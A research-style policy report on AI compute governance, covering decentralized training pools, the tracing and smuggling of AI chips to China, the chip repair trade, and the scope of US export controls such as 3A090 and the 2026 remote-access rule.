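| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 members at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
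| Pluralis-8B, May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Consumer GPUs and rented cloud GPUs | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 |

Comparing the 2026 runs with Grok 4 makes them look closer to the frontier than they were, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training runs were growing about fivefold each year. If that continued, the largest run by March 2026 would have been about three times the size of Grok 4's and about 3,000 times the size of Covenant-72B's.

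Covenant-72B is the strongest result for pooled data-center GPUs. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. To train Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues had each member train for 20 minutes and then synchronize for about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. But Covenant-72B was already dated when it appeared. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to models that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

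Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer cards. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and most of the others had workstation cards or the L40S, a smaller data-center GPU. But few can have been ordinary gaming computers, because the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory. Pluralis says its runs include rented cloud machines as well as GPUs in people's homes. The company itself ran the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for about 30% of the pool's computing power, and some of the machines for every part in between.

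The pool's combined peak speed equaled that of only about 40 H100s. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would, so about 25 H100s in one place could have matched its training speed. Its final error rate was close to that of a reference run in a normal cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of scattering the machines but not any harm from compression.

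Adding more machines would not necessarily have helped. The last part of the model was the bottleneck, but Avraham and colleagues chose not to add more copies of it because they expected the copies to drift further apart and the slower learning to outweigh the extra speed.

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table, but Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. The run trained at roughly 65% of the speed of a comparable data-center setup. At its average of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

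Another project avoids synchronized training. In the competition behind dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants downloaded the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result as a challenger. If the challenger was measurably better at predicting text, it became the new starting point for everyone. After 70 days, the 8.6-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on MMLU. A participant needed only to download and upload about 17 gigabytes, which takes a few minutes on a fast connection. However, the method wastes a lot of work, since only 203 of 2,163 challengers won, and each participant needs enough hardware to train the whole model. The participants' total compute is unknown.

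### Work that needs little communication

Running a finished model for many users requires almost no communication between sites, because each computer can hold its own copy and answer different questions. A pool of unrelated consumer cards can therefore provide inference on a large scale, as long as the model fits on each card or on a few cards in the same computer.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is partly like this. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference. An RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model can write at most 109 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token attempt takes at least a minute and a half. The text is only about 40 kilobytes, which even a slow home connection can send in a fraction of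 a second.

The card needs updated weights from time to time. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes over eight minutes to download on a 1-gigabit-per-second line. To avoid waiting, developers let the cards keep working with weights that are a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in its 2025 project INTELLECT-2, using more than 800 nodes. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

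In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts a model learns from often takes more than 90% of the time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. It describes using Apple computers to generate the attempts and a data-center GPU to do the training. The training step can also be spread across machines in different places. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a model that the company adapted from a 36-billion-parameter base entirely over the internet, using machines in several data centers.

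These projects all started from an already trained model, and anyone can download a strong one. An overseer looking for large training clusters could miss a project that improves such a model, because most of the project's hardware would be running inference at scattered sites.

### Whether pools could undermine monitoring

Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. But it also found that the compute used in decentralized runs grew about 20-fold each year from 2020 to 2025, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

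Pools could also be a problem well before then. In late 2025, the network that trained Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it could complete 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, in under nine months. Each member needs only one server with eight GPUs. A rule that covers only large data centers would therefore miss every site in the pool, unless it also limited the memory and bandwidth of exempt hardware.

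Matching the frontier is much harder, mainly because it takes so many chips. The same network would need almost 18 years to match Grok 4's training run. Doing it in about six months would take 470,000 RTX 5090s, or around 750,000 at the efficiency of the Pluralis-8B pool. Requests to join that pool came from only 612 internet addresses during the whole run.

Epoch AI concludes that pools could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to catch up with frontier training this decade. It looked at two precedents for their potential size. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached a speed that would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining network, worth about $30 billion, shows that payment can attract far more hardware. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

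The runs of 2026 support that forecast. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and none of the later runs in the table came close to that amount, so the 20-fold annual growth does not seem to have continued. The biggest companies have little reason to join such pools. They may link their own sites, but data centers of the size needed would be easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen such sites.

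Secrecy would make a pool harder to build. Covenant and Pluralis recruited strangers in public, and Pluralis published a live dashboard of its members. A secretive developer could not recruit this way and would have to buy or rent the chips, leaving at least some of the sales records that monitoring relies on. Public pools are easier to notice but may be difficult to stop, because their members can be in many countries and new ones can replace those who leave.

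More efficient training methods would let a pool of chips train more capable models even if the pool never grew. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rates Barnett cites, then in two to six years a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as capable as Grok 4.

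## Who keeps track of chips after they are resold or repaired?

Nobody tracks an AI chip for its whole life. The manufacturer knows who bought it first, and customs officials may record it crossing a border, but after a resale the only record may be an invoice held by the buyer and seller. Researchers can match about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and most of the rest probably belong to ordinary businesses. The largest known loss is to smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than double that.

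### A data-center GPU from factory to second owner

Nvidia often sells its GPUs to a server builder, such as Supermicro or Dell, rather than to the company that will use them. The builder puts several GPUs in a machine and sells it, sometimes through a distributor. A cloud company might run the server for a few years and then sell it to a broker or recycler, who finds a second owner.

| Stage | Main record | Who holds it | Who else has to be told |
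|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to server builder | Invoice, serial numbers | Both companies | Investors, but only about total revenue |
| Server builder or distributor to first owner | Order, delivery address, warranty | Seller | Customs, and sometimes a licensing agency, if the server crosses a border |
| Use by first owner | List of equipment | Owner | Normally nobody |
| First owner to broker or recycler | Invoice | Both companies | Normally nobody, unless the server leaves the country |
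| Broker to second owner | Invoice, if there is one | Buyer and seller | Normally nobody, unless the server leaves the country |
| Repair | Repair shop's own notes | Repair shop | Normally nobody |

Records are best at the first two stages, but the largest alleged diversions also happened at those stages. US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees in connection with the sale of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to an intermediary. According to the indictment, summarized in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Even an accurate invoice doesn't show where servers end up if the named buyer is a front. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to this customer long before the charges became public, so officials can know about a diversion well before outside researchers do.

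Comparing two sets of records can also expose missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. Nvidia's site visits also have limits. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one Chinese broker's $120 million order because it was so large, yet Epoch AI still lists those chips among those smuggled.

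Customs records also provide some evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it can't be used to identify particular servers. C4ADS traced 50 individual shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, but they were worth only about $13.4 million in total.

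In 2025 the US asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia introduced its own controls on exports of US AI chips that year. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that officers later found 72 servers in the airport's free trade zone. The servers were worth $12.9 million, about 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records.

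Sellers inside China trade US-restricted chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Reporters can therefore study the market as a whole, but US officials have no right to see any seller's records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute unless sellers are required to check who their customers are.

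### How many chips have a known owner

The best overall count comes from Epoch AI's ownership data for 2022 to the end of 2025. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculated from these data that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, could be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch AI groups together, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of these could also be traced with further work, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The count excludes gaming cards.

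In this count, "traced" chips are those Epoch AI has assigned to a buyer by estimate, not necessarily chips that anyone has seen. Epoch AI starts with sales revenue and divides it among buyers, using company statements and analysts' estimates. For example, Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share at 21%. The estimate for CoreWeave, the former mining company, is based partly on power capacity. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed how much capacity it had added but not how many GPUs, so Epoch AI divided the added power by the amount each GPU needs, which it put at 1,472 watts for an H100, including its share of the server and other equipment.

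These methods are reasonable for large companies but imprecise for the chips left over. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for, so their figure is only a rough guide.

Most owners in the "Other" category have no reason to hide. Epoch AI thinks the largest group is neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI and need to advertise to find customers. The category also includes national laboratories, businesses that run their own servers, and projects backed by governments outside the US, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Tesla appears under "Other" in Epoch AI's charts too, though it told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents. Some chips may not be in use yet, because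 Nvidia records a sale when the server builder receives them, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Conversely, a chip with a known owner may be in an unknown place. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover location. *AI data centers* describes its separate map of data centers, which covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten, using an earlier version limited to the largest sites, had put its coverage at 15% of chips. The two percentages measure different things, but the increase suggests that many unmapped chips were in places nobody had yet studied.

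An owner could hide untraced chips more easily in small groups. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. A million untraced chips could easily pass unnoticed if they were spread across a thousand buildings, though they would be very hard to miss in one place.

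### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain:

smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Public allegations of chip smuggling total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine-tenths of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The most uncertain number is the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a share of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a share of 10% would imply 2.8 million. After discounting doubtful allegations, this method gives a median of 530,000.

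The second method starts with the market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Combining it with another method gives an overall estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

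Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions for its second method. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

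Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that most of these passed through server builders or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they are probably among the 3.36 million chips in the "Other" category and would make up about a seventh of them.

Smuggling seems to have become harder in 2026. Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that the Chinese black-market price of a server with eight Blackwell GPUs had roughly doubled to over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), compared with around $400,000 in the US. Thubron attributes the rise partly to a US crackdown on smuggling routes, but strong demand would also raise prices. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions still bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as small parts of much larger contracts.

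### The repair trade

About a dozen small companies in China were offering repairs for banned Nvidia AI chips in July 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly fixed H100s, as well as older A100s. The US had banned the sale of H100s to China before the chip launched.

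The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes one company that had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. The company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers that imitates a data center. A dozen companies working at that rate would repair 72,000 chips a year, but the real number is probably lower because 500 is that company's monthly maximum.

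A warranty claim is one of the few occasions when a manufacturer hears about a chip again after selling it. Nvidia cannot offer warranty service for restricted chips in China, so their owners go to independent shops and Nvidia doesn't hear about the repairs. The growth of the repair trade suggests that many Chinese owners think the chips are worth using without official support, though Nvidia argues that doing so makes no technical or economic sense.

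### Gaming cards sold in shops

A gaming card usually has far fewer sales records than a data-center GPU. The manufacturer knows which wholesaler or retailer bought a batch, and the shop has a sales receipt, but the buyer may never register the warranty. The shop normally has no duty to report an ordinary sale. If the buyer later resells the card online, the website may have a record of the payment, but a cash sale may leave no record. Many of the cards that Ethereum miners sold in 2022 were sold this way.

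Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs for AI in a single year, mostly RTX 5090s and two workstation models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's speed, so if the average card matched it, a million would equal roughly 210,000 H100s, or about a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

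Factories rebuild some gaming cards for servers, as they did with the RTX 4090 in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes workers converting brand-new cards, including ones made by Nvidia itself, although the RTX 5090 is not officially available in China. The article's suggestion that factories probably convert thousands a day is a guess based on the scale of the operation. A rebuilt card has a new circuit board and cooler, so the original receipt and warranty are little help in tracing it.

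### FPGAs inside other products

An FPGA often reaches its final owner inside another product. The manufacturer sells the chip to a distributor, which sells it to a company that builds it into a radio, a car part or a weapon. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* gives examples of such products, including the Javelin anti-tank missile, the F-35 fighter, Volvo's EX90 and the Nokia equipment in AT&T's 5G network. Each company in the chain knows its own supplier and customer. But the owner of a car is unlikely to know which FPGAs are in it, and a scrapyard has little reason to record them.

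FPGAs stay in circulation longer than GPUs. Manufacturers often keep making the same model for 20 years or more. The Atlantic Council wants the US government to create a central hub for data on the FPGA supply chain. The Council is mainly concerned about shortages and tampering, but the same data would help anyone trying to trace AI-capable FPGAs.

Russia's weapons industry shows how poorly distributors can control where chips end up. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, identified at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, including FPGAs, in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Russian companies may have bought some of these legally before the 2022 sanctions. But smuggling has continued, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on US technology reaching Russia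 as well as China.

This evidence is less worrying for AI than for weapons. A missile needs only a few chips, so a distributor could miss such a small order among thousands. An AI developer would need many of the largest FPGAs with high-bandwidth memory, like the one on AMD's V80 card, and few companies have a reason to buy those in bulk. Most of the FPGAs that are hardest to trace, such as those in cars and radios, are too small or have too little memory to run a large language model.

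The whole market is also small, at about $10 billion according to the Atlantic Council. If customers spent all of that on V80 cards at $9,495 each, they would get about a million cards, with a combined TPP equal to that of only about 37,000 H100s.

### How quickly old chips stop mattering

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last several years, though their exact lifetime is disputed. Many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Heavy use shortens their lives, and industry sources told Reuters that H100s and A100s in China were failing at high rates after running nonstop for years. Repair shops fix some of these chips, which keeps them in use.

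Electricity costs are a weaker reason to retire a chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the server use about 15 cents of electricity an hour. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave rented out H100s for about $2 an hour in 2025, so electricity was only about 7% of the rental price. Replacing four H100s with one Rubin that matches their combined speed would save only around $3,000 a year in electricity. Demand for older GPUs is strong enough that Epoch AI expects CoreWeave to retire none of its capacity in 2026.

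The growth of the world's total compute matters more than chip failures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the share of the world's AI compute held in chips smuggled by the end of 2025 will fall from about 3% to about 0.5% by the end of 2027, even if none of them fail.

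That decline is less reassuring if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, because old chips run as fast as they did when new. At 30% of peak speed, 660,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month. Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so no single owner is likely to have that much compute. But an owner with a few thousand chips could train or adapt smaller models for years.

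## Which of these chips do US export controls cover?

US export controls cover new data-center GPUs and the fastest gaming cards. The entry for AI chips doesn't cover slower gaming cards, old mining cards or AMD's FPGAs with high-bandwidth memory, although an older entry may cover the FPGAs. The AI-chip entry does cover some ordinary server processors, probably by accident. In 2026 BIS opened a route for selling some data-center GPUs to China and began to regulate overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Neither change does much to control the hardware the rules leave out.

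### The thresholds for AI chips

BIS keeps a list of goods that may need an export license and gives each entry a code. AI chips come under 3A090. The text of the entry in the Federal Register (2025) sorts chips by their TPP, by their performance density, and by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centers. Density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ area in square millimeters

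The H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. The area includes only computing silicon built with the three-dimensional transistors of newer manufacturing processes.

| Designed or marketed for data centers? | TPP | Performance density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| Yes | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License |
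| Yes | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, or a license |
| Yes | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, or a license |
| No | 4,800 or more | Any | Notice to BIS, or a license |
| No | Below 4,800 | Any | Neither |

The entry does not cover data-center chips outside these bands, including every chip with a TPP below 1,600. It covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, but not memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. The 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory on AMD's V80 card therefore do not make the card subject to the controls.

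The license requirement at first applied only to China and Macau. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded the requirement because it feared that buyers elsewhere would pass chips on to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries after the expansion. BIS (2023) also began requiring exporters to put the 3A090 code on their invoices, so the first foreign buyer knows that the chip is controlled, but a later buyer may never see the invoice.

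### Why BIS added performance density

The original rule of October 2022 relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covered only chips that had, or could be programmed to have, a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its data-center GPUs that had slower links but were legal to sell in China and nearly as good for many kinds of AI work.

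In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of link speed with a test of performance density. A manufacturer could avoid a limit on TPP alone by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 have the same combined arithmetic speed as one chip at 4,800. Under the density test, each of the three needs a license if its area is 270 square millimeters or less, since 1,600 ÷ 270 is about 5.92, the density threshold.

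A manufacturer can still lower the density by making the chip larger without making it faster. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 would need an area of more than 500 square millimeters to escape the rules entirely. It would do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per square millimeter as an H100, so a customer building a powerful cluster would have to pay for a lot of extra silicon, servers and electricity.

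### Giving notice instead of getting a license

Exporters can send some chips to China under a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exception covers gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and data-center chips in the middle bands of the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes the procedure. The exporter must have a written purchase order and send BIS the chip's TPP and density, with a datasheet or other document showing its intended use and how the company markets it. BIS then has 25 days to demand a license. If BIS doesn't, the exporter receives a confirmation number to enter in the customs filing.

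One notice can cover many shipments of the same product to the same user, up to a stated quantity and value. The exporter may base both figures on estimates of future sales. These notices give BIS some idea of how many fast gaming cards are legally going to China, and to whom.

The US government learns much less about what happens to the chips after export, because a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), lets owners transfer them within China without notice. ACA also allows exports without notice to many of the other countries covered by the license requirement. Neither exception applies to sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran, or where another rule requires a license because of the buyer or the intended use.

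### How the rules count an FPGA

3A090 lists the types of chip it covers, including ASICs and "field-programmable logic devices", the legal term for FPGAs and similar chips. An FPGA with a high enough TPP would therefore need a license, just as a GPU would.

That TPP is harder to calculate than a GPU's. The text calls for the highest speed theoretically possible, but says to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature as that speed. The two are much the same for a GPU, but AMD's figures for its FPGAs with high-bandwidth memory leave out any multipliers an owner builds from lookup tables.

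The difference is unlikely to matter for the V80. Its DSP engines give it a TPP of about 560. To reach 1,600, an owner would need about 60,000 more 8-bit multipliers, all running at the DSP engines' maximum clock rate. Dividing the card's 2.6 million lookup tables among them would give each multiplier about 43, which is probably too few, and leave none for the rest of the circuit. The published language-model circuit for the V80 also runs at less than a quarter of the maximum clock rate. The difference could matter for a much larger FPGA, and BIS would then need to say which figure counts.

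FPGAs also have a separate, older entry, 3A001.a.7, which isn't based on AI performance. In 2001 the *Commerce Control List* applied it to chips with more than 30,000 usable logic gates, a tiny number by current standards. A correction in the Federal Register (2020) removed the simplest programmable devices from the entry's explanatory note. The entry now covers FPGAs with more than 700 digital connections, or with serial links that can carry a combined 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction.

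The V80 has 800 gigabits per second of networking, so its chip appears to meet the test for serial links. Exporting it to China may require a license because of how quickly it moves data, even though its TPP is about a third of the lowest threshold for AI chips. This helps if the aim is to keep large FPGAs out of Chinese AI clusters, but only by coincidence. The test would not distinguish between a chip with enough fast memory to run a language model and one that can only direct network traffic.

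### Five chips under the rules

The table below applies the rules to five chips. The RTX 4090's TPP is calculated from the RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704, which is 27% higher. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D by disabling about a ninth of the RTX 4090's calculating units. The CMP 170HX's figure is based on the theoretical speed Xing gives for the chip, 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Type | TPP | Status for export to China |
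|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | About 5,300 | Covered by 3A090; NAC exception available after notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming card for China | About 4,700 | Not covered by 3A090 |
| Alveo V80 | FPGA card for servers | About 560 | Not covered by 3A090; its chip appears to meet the older FPGA test |
| CMP 170HX | Mining card from 2021 | About 800 | Not covered by 3A090 |
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ | Server CPU | About 3,000 | Covered by 3A090; NAC exception available after notice to BIS |

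TPP measures only arithmetic, so it can miss much of what the mining card and the FPGA can do. The mining card, the CMP 170HX, has about 5% of an H100's TPP but 45% of its memory bandwidth, and 3A090 sets no threshold for a processor's memory.

Chips outside 3A090 can still be restricted. A separate anti-terrorism control, 3A991.p, applies to a much wider range of slower chips, but requires a license for exports to far fewer countries. Sanctions also restrict sales of many ordinary electronics to Russia.

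### Server processors caught by accident

The Xeon in the table is a general-purpose processor (CPU), the kind of chip that runs websites and databases. It meets the thresholds because Intel has added circuits for multiplying matrices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found 13 Intel Xeons that appeared to require notice to BIS before export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three CPUs from Tachyum appeared to need a full license.

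CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend 3A090 to cover CPUs. The list of chip types in 3A090 leaves them out, while the anti-terrorism control that BIS updated at the same time includes them by name. But the list gives only examples, so 3A090 covers any chip that meets its performance thresholds.

CPU makers seldom publish a figure for operations per second, so CSET calculated it:

operations per second = operations per core in each clock cycle × number of cores × clock rate

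The Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 2.9 GHz, its top speed with all cores busy, it performs about 380 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 3,040. Dividing that by roughly 1,500 square millimeters of silicon gives a performance density of about 2, which is inside one of the bands that require notice.

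At the chip's guaranteed base speed of 1.9 GHz, the same calculation gives a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of 1.3, which puts the chip outside every band. CSET uses the higher speed where the manufacturer publishes one, in keeping with the requirement to count the theoretical maximum. But it notes that BIS has not told companies which speed to use for a CPU, so two careful exporters could classify the same product differently.

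These CPUs are of some use for AI. CSET reports that Alibaba's cloud business advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. Exempting CPUs would give Chinese companies more hardware for running models and could free their scarce GPUs for training.

However, CSET expects controls to push Chinese customers toward Chinese CPUs. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, though only part of that came from server chips. Manufacturers could disable the matrix circuits in the chips they sell there, which would preserve their sales and remove most of the chips' AI capability. That seems a reasonable result for both sides. If BIS does nothing, the number of CPUs over the thresholds will keep growing, because manufacturers are competing to improve AI performance.

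Enforcement is harder for CPUs too. At the time of the study, BIS guidance was for chip factories to look more closely at any design with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely have such memory, so CSET wants a different warning sign for CPUs.

### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licenses to send China the data-center chips in the top bands of the table. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is just above that of AMD's MI325X, one of the rule's two examples, which has a TPP of 20,919 according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).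 The other example, Nvidia's H200, has a TPP of 15,832, while the newer B200 is far over the limit at 36,000.

To meet the conditions, a chip must already have been on sale in the US, and shipments of it to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

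The policy changes almost nothing for resold chips. It applies only to exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a license to move a used H100 from Singapore to China, for example. A broker in the US could apply, but would have trouble certifying how many units the manufacturer had shipped or whether American customers were waiting for more. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, which suggests it had in mind large deals with manufacturers rather than a trade in second-hand cards.

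The new policy matters more for its limit on memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a processor can read a model. This is the first time the rules for these licenses have covered bandwidth as well as computing speed. But the limit is nearly twice the H100's bandwidth and more than three times the RTX 5090's, so it doesn't affect any gaming card, mining card or FPGA discussed here.

The licensing route may get little use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

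### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule a significant departure from it.

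BIS guidance from May 31 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever their subsidiaries are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, 2026).

The rule that took effect on November 19 goes further by requiring a license to send 3A090 chips to any foreign data center that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centers that share their work over a network count together. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold, as would four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 30% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take almost three years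 to do as much computing as GPT-4's training run.

The rule also covers some chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs a license from BIS if it starts using installed chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to get one. Sellers must collect evidence of how a data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS presumes the seller knew about any forbidden use.

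3A090 also covers top gaming cards, including Nvidia's RTX 5090, and license exceptions such as NAC do not apply to this part of the rule. About 1,790 RTX 5090s would exceed 12 million TPP. A data center would need about 2,550 RTX 4090Ds to reach the same total, but 3A090 does not cover that card, so an exporter could supply all of them without a license under the new rule. An exporter could also supply mining cards and V80s without a license, though an operator would need more than 21,000 V80s to reach that total.

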